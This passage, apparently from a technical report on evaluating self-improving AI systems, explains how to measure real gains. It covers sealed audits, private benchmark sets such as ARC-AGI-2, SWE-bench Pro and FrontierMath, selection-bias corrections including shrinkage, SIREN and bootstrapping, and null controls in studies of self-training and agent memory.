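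The correct method is to average each version's attempts at each task, take the difference between the two versions' averages, and calculate the standard error from the 306 differences. A common mistake is to treat five attempts at 306 tasks as 1,530 independent results, which would give a standard error of 0.8 points, far too small.

### Keeping the tasks sealed

The most secure arrangement is for someone outside the development team to hold the tasks and answers, run the frozen system on their own machines, and release only the results specified in the plan. ARC Prize does something close to this when it verifies outside submissions. Developers submit a program that needs no manual setup. ARC Prize staff check that the code does not log sensitive information or call unknown services, then replace the public tasks with hidden ones and run the program.

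The system should have access to the task it is working on and nothing else from the audit. The answers, the grader and the results of other tasks belong on a separate machine, and the holder should clear working files after each task. Logs also need protection because they contain the tasks and the attempted solutions. The holder can keep them to check disputed results and release them when the task set is retired.

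Network access is harder to restrict, because many agents depend on a commercial model that runs on its provider's servers. ARC Prize requires these providers not to retain data, but acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. It also keeps web search off, since search queries could expose the tasks. Competition entries attempt ARC Prize's hidden tasks without internet access, which rules out commercial models.

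One way to detect a leak is to compare scores on public and hidden tasks. Public tasks are more exposed, so ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap between the two scores as a possible sign that the hidden tasks have leaked. It also expects the scores to be within 3 points of each other before it verifies an outside submission on ARC-AGI-2. With 120 hidden tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of 4.6 points, so some honest submissions would probably fail this test by chance.

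Sealed tasks may also have been in the model's training data before the search began. If both versions use the same model, memorised answers may shrink the measured gain by letting both pass, or inflate it if the final version is better at retrieving them. Developers can reduce the risk by using tasks newer than the model. Epoch AI checked that the published knowledge cutoff of every model it tested came before any of its Erdős problems was solved. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* instead uses private commercial code and public code whose licences make AI companies likely to exclude it from training. These choices make exposure less likely but do not rule it out.

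### Using a final set more than once

Once an audit's result guides a revision, the audit can no longer serve as a final test. It becomes another selection set, as a reused confirmation set does, even if the developers never see any of the tasks.

Developers who expect to need several audits can write new tasks for each one, hold some tasks in reserve from the start, or allow a fixed number of evaluations on one set. New tasks have had less time to leak but may differ in difficulty from the old ones. Reserve tasks are comparable with the first set but get older before they are used.

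Even with fresh tasks, each additional audit gives a system that hasn't improved another chance to pass. Three independent audits at the 5% level have up to a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive, so developers who plan three should test each at about 1.7%, a third of 5%. The table shows how many tasks are then needed to detect a 5-point gain with a 10% disagreement rate and 80% power.

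| Plan for up to three audits | Tasks needed | What developers may see after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks each time | 408 per audit, 1,225 in total | Everything |
| One set, pass or fail only | 408 | Only that the system failed |
| One set, exact gain revealed | About 1,870 | The size of the gain |

Pass-or-fail answers need so few tasks because the developers stop at the first pass. A second look happens only after a failure, and a third only after two failures. Only one sequence of earlier results can lead to each look, so dividing the error level by three is enough.

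Revealing exact gains creates many more possible histories. The measured gain on n tasks can take 2n + 1 values, and the developers might build a different system in response to each one. By the third look there are (2n + 1)² histories, and the guarantee has to cover all of them. This is the worst case, and honest developers would probably do much less damage by seeing the gain. But if they want the guarantee and also want to know why a version failed, using fresh tasks is more efficient.

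Another drawback of a shared set is that if the starting version happened to do well on it, every revision is compared with the same inflated score. The measured gain of a system that passes on the third look is also likely to be too high, because two others failed first. Developers can allow for this by reporting a 98.3% interval, which extends 2.39 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96.

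### How existing private test sets work

Kaggle still regularly uses a private leaderboard, for which the organisers hold the answers. Each competition sets its own daily limit on submissions, according to Packt's guide to Kaggle. Entrants choose their final solutions, usually two, before the competition closes, and Kaggle then reveals the private scores once. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* describes some competitions in which entrants never receive the test data and Kaggle runs their code on it.

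Making entrants choose their submissions before they see private scores limits selection on the final set. In the forum thread *Increase submissions limit*, an organiser at DrivenData, another competition site, explains that one of its contests instead automatically ranks entrants by their best private score among all submissions. With 1,000 private items and a 10% disagreement rate, the best of 50 equally good submissions would score about 1.6 points too high, compared with 0.4 for the best of two.

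ARC Prize adds a layer to Kaggle's system. The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark has 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). During a competition, the public standings use the semi-private set, to which teams made 15,154 submissions in 2025. ARC Prize also tests selected commercial models on semi-private tasks, normally running each configuration once, and tells providers not to use these tests for development. Only a few trusted parties can access the private set. ARC Prize scores competition entries on it once, after the contest closes, and teams must publish their solutions before they learn the result, so they cannot revise or withhold an entry because it scored poorly.

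The best private score on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 was 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the next year's winner reached 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% target. Systems can now solve most of the tasks, so the set can no longer measure much further progress. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* announced that 2026 would be the benchmark's last year in the official Kaggle contest, and the newer ARC-AGI-3 is already in use.

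SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks and 276 commercial tasks from the private code of start-up companies. Scale AI publishes results for the commercial tasks but not their code. It keeps the held-out tasks private, so outside developers cannot query them at will, and intends to use them later to check whether systems have overfitted to the public tasks. The held-out tasks come from different software projects, so a lower score on them could just mean that they are harder. It would be better evidence of overfitting if a new version of a system improved less on the held-out tasks than on the public ones.

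FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, is less tightly sealed. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems and has the solutions to all but a planned holdout of 50, for which it receives only the problem statements. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results. OpenAI can test its own models as often as it likes on the problems it has solutions for. In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material. Withholding the solutions protects the holdout better than a promise does, but a company that has the problem statements can still work out its own answers.

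A revised version of the benchmark remains in use. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 338 problems, 12 of them public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset.

The table shows the smallest gain each set could reliably detect if two versions had different results on 20% of its tasks, assuming a 5% significance level, 80% power and one attempt per task.

| Private set | Tasks | Smallest detectable gain (points) |
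|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, planned holdout | 50 | 16.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2, private | 120 | 11.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro, commercial | 276 | 7.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro, held-out | 858 | 4.3 |

The smaller sets can detect the big differences between generations of models, but only the largest could detect the gain of a few points that one more round of self-modification might bring.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because few people can check the tasks. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken, for instance because the tests require details missing from the instructions. OpenAI examined only the public tasks, but the private ones may have similar faults. The best public pass rate on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3%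 in eight months, and OpenAI no longer recommends it.

If 30% of the tasks in an audit are impossible for both versions, developers need 437 tasks to get 306 sound ones. Tests that accept incomplete solutions are a worse problem, because they can make the final version appear to have improved when it has not. Developers would therefore benefit from having people outside the team attempt the tasks and check the grader before the audit begins.

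## Estimating the optimism that remains

A sealed final audit with several hundred tasks measures the true gain directly, but many developers have only the records of a finished search and perhaps a few unused tasks. They can use the records to correct for the luck of the winning version, but detecting errors that affect every version alike requires tasks that the search never used.

### Shrinking the winner's lead

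When a round produces several candidates, the simplest correction multiplies the winner's lead over their average measured gain by h² and adds the result to that average. In the selection model described earlier, h² is the share of the variance in measured gains that reflects real differences between candidates.

Hu and Tang estimate this share from a loop's own task-by-task results. Suppose four candidates attempt 100 tasks and score 9, 2, 1 and 0 points higher than the incumbent.

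1. The average gain is 3 points, so the winner leads the average by 6.
2. The variance of the four gains is (36 + 1 + 4 + 9)/3, or 16.7.
3. Any two candidates get different results on about 20 tasks, so the noise particular to each candidate has a variance of about 10.
4. The remaining variance, 6.7, reflects real differences. That is 40% of the total, so h² is 0.4.
5. The corrected gain is 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4 points instead of 9.

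Four candidates are too few to estimate a variance well, so Hu and Tang pool the data from all rounds so far. Across nine settings, their estimates of how much of the winners' leads was real were off by 0.10 on average. With 16 tasks, the uncorrected leads were about 5.0 points too high on average, and the correction brought the average within 0.6 points of the held-out result. A single run's estimate is much less reliable. With 16 tasks, its standard deviation was 0.12 to 0.21, so a true share of 0.3 could easily come out as 0.1 or 0.5.

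Keeping a fixed percentage of every lead is correct only if the true effects and the noise are normally distributed. Hu and Tang cite work on selection in Bayesian statistics, including Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), for the general form of such corrections.

### Error that all the candidates share

Hu and Tang also applied the correction to whole runs, shrinking each accepted candidate's lead and adding up the corrected gains. In 151 runs with 16 selection tasks, the reported gain was 10.8 points too high on average before the correction and 0.7 points too high after it.

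That average combines large errors in opposite directions. Among the runs with greedy acceptance, the average error within a setting ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. The correction removed too much on question classification, where the first accepted changes were large, real improvements, and too little on bank messages and mathematics.

Shrinkage reduced the root-mean-square error, which counts both bias and scatter, from 15.5 to 10.7 points. Subtracting the average optimism of 10.8 points from every reported gain would have done almost as well, leaving an error of about 11.1. But developers can use shrinkage without knowing the average optimism, which they could learn only from held-out tasks.

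The correction fails within settings because it changes only the winner's lead over the other candidates. An error in the incumbent's score shifts every candidate's measured gain by the same amount, so it remains in the average gain and in the corrected gain. On a reused set, that error accumulates over several rounds of selection.

The selection model can also correct the average gain if developers have an estimate of μ, the average true effect of a proposal. With K candidates and a shared error of variance c², the corrected average is

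μ + (average measured gain − μ) × s²/(s² + e² + Kc²)

where s² is the variance of the true effects and e² that of the noise particular to each candidate. In the example, s² is 6.7, and e² and c² are both about 10, so the multiplier is 6.7/56.7, or 0.12. If pilot runs suggest that the average proposal lowers the score by 3 points, the corrected average is −2.3 points. Adding the winner's real lead of 2.4 gives a gain of 0.1 points. If μ is zero, the gain is 2.8 points.

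The same test results therefore support an estimate of 0.1, 2.8 or 5.4 points, depending on what developers assume about proposals in general. To estimate μ well, developers need pilot runs on the same kind of task with a large evaluation set. Even then, the formula assumes fresh tasks in every round.

### A small audit sample

Measuring the gain on tasks not used in selection avoids these assumptions. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on such tasks, then compared the measured gain with the gain on 300 other held-out tasks. The table shows the average error and, after the slash, the root-mean-square error, both in points.

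| Estimate of the gain | 16 selection tasks | 64 selection tasks | 256 selection tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported gain | +10.8 / 15.5 | +6.1 / 9.0 | +1.8 / 4.7 |
| After shrinkage | +0.7 / 10.7 | −0.7 / 7.6 | −1.4 / 5.3 |
| Audit on 16 tasks | 0.0 / 10.7 | −0.3 / 11.9 | +0.1 / 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 tasks | 0.0 / 5.7 | −0.1 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 tasks | −0.1 / 4.4 | −0.1 / 4.9 | 0.0 / 5.1 |

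An audit that scores two instructions on 64 tasks takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 used by a loop that tests four candidates on 16 tasks for 20 rounds. The audit removed the average bias and cut the root-mean-square error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. A loop with 64 selection tasks uses four times as many evaluations as one with 16, but its reported gain was still less accurate than the audit's estimate.

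An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as the gains, which averaged 6.2 points in the runs with 16 selection tasks. It also roughly matches the formula for paired differences. If two versions get different results on a fifth of tasks, the standard error on 64 tasks is about √(0.20/64), or 5.6 points, and a 95% interval extends about 11 points on each side. An audit of this size can show that a reported gain of 25 points is far too high when the true gain is 2, but it cannot distinguish a gain of 3 points from none. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 500 tasks.

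The value of a small audit also depends on the size of the selection set. With 256 selection tasks, the reported gain had a smaller error than an audit on 64 or even 128 tasks, because its bias was only 1.8 points and the audits were noisier. Developers with a large selection set therefore need a large audit too.

### How SIREN works

SIREN, a method that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose, uses a pool of unused tasks both to choose among several versions and to measure the result. It starts once the search has finished, and has six steps:

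1. Freeze a shortlist of versions that the search produced.
2. Run every version on the shortlist on a separate pool of tasks.
3. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
4. Give each version a weight based on its score on the scoring half.
5. Average the versions' scores on the held-out half, using those weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new splits, ten times in the main experiments, and average the results.

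The softmax function gives a version with score S, written as a fraction, a weight proportional to e^(S/τ), and the weights add up to 1. A lower temperature τ favours high scores more strongly. Suppose two versions score 60% and 50% on both halves. With τ at 0.1, their weights are 73% and 27%, and the estimate is 57.3%. With τ at 1, which Xu and colleagues used in their main experiments, the weights are 52% and 48%, and the estimate is 55.2%, close to the plain average of 55%.

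A multiplier bootstrap then gives a confidence interval. For each task, the program calculates how much that task moved the estimate, both directly through the held-out scores and indirectly through the weights. It subtracts the average contribution from each task's contribution, multiplies the difference by a random number drawn from a normal distribution, and adds up the results. Repeating this 2,000 times, without running the search again, shows how much the estimate would vary with a different set of tasks. Within each repetition, a task keeps the same random number whatever its role in each split, which preserves the correlations between splits.

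The smooth weights make the interval more reliable. If each split picked only the top scorer, the choice between two nearly equal versions could change from one split to the next, and the bootstrap formula would not account for that variation. In simulations with two versions of slightly different quality, 95% intervals based on the top scorer contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for intervals based on softmax weights.

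In further simulations with 100 to 2,000 tasks and up to ten versions, SIREN's 95% intervals contained the right value 93.9 to 95.9% of the time. For ten versions, the intervals were about 13 points wide with 100 tasks and 5.5 with 500.

Xu and colleagues also simulated two equally good systems, one chosen as the best of 50 equally good versions and the other as the best of three. On 500 tasks, the first scored 4.0 points too high and the second 1.5 points too high, so the first came out ahead 94% of the time. SIREN's estimates were within 0.4 points of the truth, and the two systems' intervals always overlapped, so neither system was wrongly judged better. This is partly because requiring intervals not to overlap is a stricter standard than comparing two scores.

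### SIREN on real language models

The main experiments used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Xu and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on 100 questions per subject, using random search or MIPROv2 at four budgets, giving 176 combinations. They kept shortlists of six to ten prompts and evaluated them on more than 1,000 other questions.

Each method's estimate was compared with a reference value for the softmax-weighted rule, calculated from many random splits. The top scorer's result differed from this reference by 1.85 points on average, and SIREN's estimate differed by 0.24. This comparison favors SIREN because the reference is the quantity SIREN estimates. Developers who report the top score usually intend to deploy the top scorer, not a weighted mixture.

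SIREN's estimate can fall below the top score by much more than the selection bias. In a random search on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, the best prompt scored 32.4%, and SIREN's estimate was 21.3%. Xu and colleagues also repeatedly split the questions in half, picked the best prompt on one half, and scored it on the other. The average was 32.3%, so the top score had almost no selection bias. SIREN's estimate was 11 points lower because the shortlist contained much worse prompts, and a temperature of 1 gave them nearly as much weight as the best one.

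A later analysis in the same paper judged each method against a target for its own rule. The average error was 0.22 points for the top score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both got the direction of the change from the default prompt right in 165 of 176 combinations. Most of the apparent advantage in the main comparison therefore came from the choice of target. Both analyses treated the observed questions as the whole population, so neither shows how far the top score would fall on new questions.

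One experiment did use new questions: Xu and colleagues ran nested cross-validation on the law questions, repeating the complete search 20 times. SIREN's estimates averaged 32.7%, while the weighted rule scored 32.0% on questions outside the search and the prompts that the searches returned scored 32.4%. The agreement is good, but the experiment covers only one model and one kind of search.

SIREN also treats the completed search as fixed, so its interval accounts for a different draw of evaluation tasks but not for another search that might have produced a better or worse shortlist. In a separate experiment with ten searches, the difference between one search's weighted rule and the average returned prompt had a 95% interval from −3.0 to +1.9 points. That was too wide to show that the two were within a point of each other, the standard Xu and colleagues had set.

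For a self-modifying system that will run as a single version, developers could use a low temperature or select the top scorer in each split. With either choice, the interval may be slightly too narrow when versions have similar scores. If developers already know which version they will deploy, they can test it and the starting version on the whole pool, as in an ordinary final audit.

### Bootstrapping the choice of version

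A bootstrap can estimate selection bias without any new tasks. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, designed their method for choosing a model's settings by cross-validation, but it also works with a single selection set. It needs a table with a row for each task and a column for each version. For 100 tasks, the steps are:

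1. Draw 100 rows at random with replacement. About 63 of the tasks will appear at least once, and about 37 will not appear at all.
2. Find the version with the highest pass rate on the drawn rows.
3. Record that version's pass rate on the tasks left out.
4. Repeat a few hundred times and average the recorded pass rates.

The left-out tasks played no part in that particular choice, so luck in the choice does not inflate the recorded score. The average of these scores estimates how well a version chosen this way performs. If one version is so much better that it wins every time, the average is its ordinary score. Developers can estimate the gain by subtracting the starting version's pass rate on the same left-out tasks.

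Tsamardinos and colleagues found that the method estimated the bias about as well as nested cross-validation. It also takes less computation because it avoids nested cross-validation's repeated searches. Its confidence intervals were accurate or somewhat too wide on real data.

An earlier shortcut, by Tibshirani and Tibshirani, subtracts the lowest error any model achieved on each fold from the chosen model's error on that fold, then adds the average difference to the chosen model's overall error. This correction is too large when folds are small. If each fold holds a single item and there are many models, at least one will almost always get that item right, so the correction doubles the measured error. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that an error rate of 70% would become 140%. Their bootstrap avoids this by drawing from all the items at once.

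*Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a faster variant that resamples whole folds instead of single items. Developers of a coding agent could likewise resample whole software projects, which would keep related tasks together.

The main weakness of the bootstrap for an improvement loop is that it repeats the choice among versions but not the writing of them. If adaptive reuse has produced a version that suits only the selection tasks, that version also does well on the tasks left out of each draw, so the estimate stays too high.

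The bootstrap also cannot replay a loop in which each version builds on the last. If the drawn tasks had led the loop to accept a different candidate in round 3, the later candidates would have been rewrites of that one, and no test results exist for them. The table may also be missing some scores, since loops that score in stages, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, test weaker agents on fewer tasks.

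### Intervals for the winner

Developers might instead keep the winner's score and report an interval around it that contains the true score at the stated rate. An ordinary confidence interval does not do this. Xu and colleagues tested one in a simulation with 50 equally good versions and 500 tasks. The winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its 95% interval contained the true score only 49.3% of the time. Whenever an interval missed, it lay entirely above the true score. The intervals were more than wide enough for the variation in the winner's score between simulations, so they missed because they were centred too high.

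Statisticians call this problem inference on winners, after work such as Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's *Inference on Winners* (2024). The simplest valid method is to make the intervals wide enough to cover all the candidates' true scores at once. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 versions, each interval extends 3.29 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, or about 7.2 points for scores near 60% on 500 tasks. At least 95% of the time, all 50 intervals contain their true scores, including the interval for whichever version wins.

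Unlike SIREN or the bootstrap, this interval describes the particular version that was selected. Its midpoint is still the inflated score, so the lower limit is more informative. The interval assumes that all 50 versions were written without using the selection tasks. If earlier results influenced later versions, the count has to include every version that different results could have produced, as in the earlier argument about limited feedback, and the interval becomes much wider.

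| Method | Data needed | What it estimates | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Task-by-task results for all the candidates in each round | The gain from accepted changes | Error shared by all the candidates |
| Shrinkage with an estimate of μ | The same, plus pilot runs with a large evaluation set | The gain from accepted changes | A pilot that does not match the run, and reuse of tasks |
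| Small audit sample | Unused tasks, run on the starting and current versions | The current version's true gain | Gains smaller than the sampling error |
| SIREN | A frozen shortlist and a separate pool of tasks | The score of a weighted choice from the shortlist | The top scorer's own score, and variation between searches |
| Bootstrap bias correction | Results for every version on every selection task | The average score of a version chosen in this way | Versions shaped by the selection tasks |
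| Interval covering every version | Each version's score and standard error | A range for the winner's true score | Versions shaped by the selection tasks, and an inflated midpoint |

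## Measuring the gain that appears when nothing has improved

Formulas for the remaining optimism depend on assumptions about noise and selection. A null control, a run in which no real improvement is possible, measures that optimism directly.

The easiest control is to run the whole evaluation twice on an unchanged system, treating the second copy as if a search had produced it. This detects measurement errors, including inconsistent answers, unreliable graders and statistical methods that count random changes as progress. It can't detect the bias from selecting a version whose score was raised by luck, because the control involves no selection between versions.

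To measure that luck, developers have to run the whole loop with proposals that cannot help, such as rewordings of the incumbent's instructions. The loop scores and accepts them as usual, so any gain it reports comes from selection and repeated testing alone. This method does not require the assumption of independent errors used in the calculation for a loop of equally good proposals. The rewordings should change about as many results as real proposals do, since exact copies of the incumbent would differ too little. Subtracting the false gain from a real run's gain may remove too much, because selection bias is largest when the candidates are equally good.

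Chen and colleagues also count a loop with shuffled feedback as a null control. In this loop, the proposer receives results that no longer match the work they describe. The control shows how much of the gain developers would wrongly credit to the feedback. A held-out gain in this control may still be real, because the proposer can find improvements from general knowledge.

### Repeating the evaluation of an unchanged system

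Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, tested only the grader. They reran the tests on code changes that agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive had already written, six times each on one machine. Of 1,929 recorded verdicts, 23 (1.2%) differed from all six reruns. The best agent kept its lead of 100 solved tasks to the runner-up's 87. But the agents did not attempt the tasks again, and the search history stayed fixed, so the experiment does not show whether a different early verdict would have changed the rest of the search.

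Repeating the attempts as well can reveal much more noise. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) reports eleven runs of an unchanged robot-control model on the same 324 simulated episodes. The best and worst success rates differed by 14.5 points, whereas independent episodes would typically produce a range of about 9 points. The cause is unknown. A standard error calculated from one run would have missed the extra variation.

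### One answer per problem

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used null controls to study self-training, in which a model learns from solutions it wrote itself. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, for three rounds of 256 mathematics problems each. At every checkpoint they generated 128 answers per test problem, plus one with random sampling turned off. They evaluated a frozen copy of the original model in the same way.

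An average score can rise while a model forgets things it could do before, so the experiment tracked which problems the model gained and lost. On 200 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, with one answer per problem, the frozen copy seemed to lose 9 problems and learn 6. With 128 answers per problem in each evaluation, one of the "lost" problems had a pass rate of 89.8% both times, and the pass rate on one of the "learned" problems fell from 13.3% to 2.3%.

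The answers still vary between evaluations when random sampling is turned off, mainly because servers process many requests together. Of the 200 verdicts, 16 changed between evaluations with 64 requests in progress at once, compared with 4 when requests were processed one at a time.

Xu and colleagues therefore estimated each problem's pass rate from all 128 answers. They counted a problem as solved if its rate reached 59% and unsolved if it fell below 41%, which are two standard errors from 50%. A problem with a rate in between kept its previous status. By this rule, one problem changed from solved to unsolved for the frozen copy, and none changed from unsolved to solved.

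### Problems that seemed out of reach

Some researchers also ask whether training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. A common statistic counts the problems that the original model never answered correctly in a fixed number of attempts but that the trained model answers correctly at least once.

Xu and colleagues applied this statistic to the frozen copy, using 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME mathematics contests. The copy failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 problems. When they tested it again, it solved 7 of those 25 at least once. Chance alone can easily produce this result. If a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, it has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts in one evaluation and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next.

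All seven problems had exactly one correct answer, so requiring two reduced the false gain from 7 of 25 to zero. But the new threshold was tested only on the comparison that had suggested it.

Every training run had begun with its own evaluation of the untrained model, so eleven evaluations could be compared without further runs. Any of them could serve as the "before" and any of the other ten as the "after", which made 110 comparisons. Even when two correct answers were required, the untrained model seemed to gain 5.8% of its unsolved problems on average, and 13.6% in the worst comparison. At the average rate, a set of 25 problems would show no false gains about one time in five. One self-training run had gained 1 of 21 problems, or 4.8%, which is no better than the untrained model's average.

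Requiring five correct answers reduced the average false gain to 0.3%, but the right threshold depends on the benchmark and the number of attempts. Measuring the false gain also takes more repeats than most studies have. When Xu and colleagues used only four of the eleven evaluations, their estimate for the two-answer rule ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they used. They needed nine to keep the estimate within 2 points of the full result.

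### A test without a threshold

Their replacement has three steps:

1. Pool the eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gives a baseline of 1,408 answers for each problem.
2. For each problem, use Fisher's exact test to calculate how often the trained model would do at least this well if its pass rate had not changed.
3. Choose which problems to count as improved so that the false discovery rate, the expected share of false detections among all detections, is at most 5%.

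Suppose the untrained model got none of its 1,408 answers right. If the trained model gets one of 128 right, the p-value is 128/1,536, or 8.3%. If it gets two right, the p-value is 0.7%. The usual procedure for the third step ranks the p-values of all 60 problems from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than k × 5%/60, and counts the first k problems as improved.

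To check the method, Xu and colleagues treated each of the eleven frozen evaluations in turn as the trained model and compared it with the other ten. They found no false improvements. With only eleven checks, the false detection rate could still be as high as about 24% per run, though the upper limit based on the 660 individual tests is about 0.5% per test.

### What survived

Xu and colleagues compared self-training with distillation, in which the model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, in this case gpt-oss-120b. One self-training method, STaR, kept the model's own solutions if their final answers were correct. Another kept solutions that agreed with the most common of the model's eight answers. A third used reinforcement learning to reward agreement with the most common answer. All the methods used the same training problems.

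The table shows the results on AIME, where the untrained model scored about 18%. It had solved 22 of the 60 problems at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Multiple figures in a cell are from separate training runs.

| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Improved, 22 rarely solved problems | Improved, other 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| STaR | +1.8 | 2 | 9 |
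| Majority vote, reinforcement learning | +1.6 | 1 | 11 |
| Distillation | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 | 26, 26, 25 |
| None (eleven frozen checks) | not applicable | 0 | 0 |

Distillation clearly improved more of the rarely solved problems than any kind of self-training did. Some of this advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for distillation's larger overall gain. After a Bonferroni correction, each distillation run still showed improvement on six or seven rarely solved problems, compared with none or one for majority voting. Self-training produced some real gains, but mostly on problems the model could already solve more often.

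It is less clear whether distillation makes previously unsolved problems solvable. The untrained model had never solved 10 of the 22 rare problems. Across all runs, distillation improved five of these and self-training improved two, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). Ten of the rare problems came from the 2026 contest, which took place after the model's training data ended. Distillation improved six of those and self-training improved two, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.17).

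Self-training caused real losses. Xu and colleagues measured them on 1,163 problems that the untrained model solved about half the time, where changes are easiest to see.

| Training | Problems learned | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 149 | 106 |
| Majority vote | 145 | 88 |
| None (median of frozen sequences) | 10 | 8 |

STaR's average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the same run in which it lost 106 problems. Under each method, more than half of the losses involved a fall in pass rate larger than any change in the frozen model. Because the problems were chosen to be near the borderline, these counts do not show how much a model would forget on ordinary tasks.

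Distillation seemed to lose even more, 177 problems, but Xu and colleagues excluded that figure. The trained model had adopted its teacher's longer style, and the share of answers cut off by the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. Accuracy went up among the answers that finished. The frozen copy could not have revealed this error because its answers never got longer, so a clean null control does not rule out errors that training introduces.

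### Variation between full reruns

A frozen copy also can't show how much the outcome of training varies. Two runs of majority-vote training used the same method, data and budget, but on a common set of 175 problems, one learned 20 and lost 11, while the other learned 19 and lost 29.

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and consult them later. They tested two such methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on three benchmarks, starting each of three runs with an empty memory. An agent without memory served as the baseline.

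The baseline varied from run to run, and adding memory usually increased the variation. With memory, the standard deviation was higher than the baseline's in 17 of 24 combinations of method and task category. On 180 GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. The largest gap was 10.4 points, in a category with only 48 tasks. Three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well, and both methods share baseline runs, so the count of 17 is only moderately strong evidence.

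The agents' notes suggest how small differences can grow. When a map website failed to load, some agents estimated the distance with a formula instead. This sometimes gave the right answer, so they saved the formula in a note. The earlier an agent saved the note, the more often it used the formula on later tasks.

ReasoningBank's average gain on the WebArena benchmark was 1.5 points over three runs, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Those runs used the benchmark's default order, in which easier tasks tend to come first. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent scored 4.5 points below the baseline. This shows that even a repeatable gain may depend on task order, but shuffling is not a null control because the feedback was still correct.

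### Running the loop with false feedback

In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two language models write tests for programming problems over three rounds. After each round, each model received feedback on which known faulty programs each of its tests had caught. In a placebo version, the prompts and the number of programs caught stayed the same, but the feedback randomly shuffled which test was reported to have caught which program. They then measured how many other faulty programs the tests caught.

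On 114 problems, real feedback beat the placebo by 0.13 percentage points with one model and trailed it by 0.50 with the other. On 138 further problems, real feedback led by 1.99 points (95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 3.88) and 0.28 points (from −1.41 to 2.03). Liang and colleagues had decided in advance to call real feedback and the placebo equivalent only if the whole interval lay within 2 points of zero, and real feedback superior only if the whole interval lay above 2. Neither result met either standard. When they compared equal numbers of usable tests, the differences were −0.30 and 0.78 points. Most of the change from working in rounds therefore appeared without accurate feedback, though such feedback may have helped slightly.

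Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control for prompt optimization in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite instructions after seeing its answers alongside either the correct answers or deliberately wrong ones. The wrong answers did not significantly reduce test accuracy on any of three benchmarks. They suggest this is probably because the rewrites mostly gave general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers short. With 30 runs of each basic version, the experiment had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect but could have missed a smaller one.

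Training a model's weights on random feedback can also raise its benchmark score substantially. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark and the training made it better at recalling the answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the same model improved steadily on newly generated problems only when the rewards were correct. But other researchers have reported gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, so memorization may not be the whole explanation.

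## What a clean held-out gain does not establish

Suppose a sealed final audit with enough tasks finds that the final version of a system beats the starting version by 8 points. The developers can conclude that the final version would also score higher on further tasks of the same kind, marked by the same grader. The audit alone does not establish that the system does better work, that the gain came from the system rewriting itself, that the loop would succeed again, or that the system has become better at improving itself.

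### When the graders share errors

A grader that systematically prefers certain answers, such as long or confident ones, gives some versions higher scores than their work deserves. A loop that selects on those scores will tend to favor versions whose answers match the preference. Testing on fresh tasks does not remove the error if the audit's grader has the same preference.

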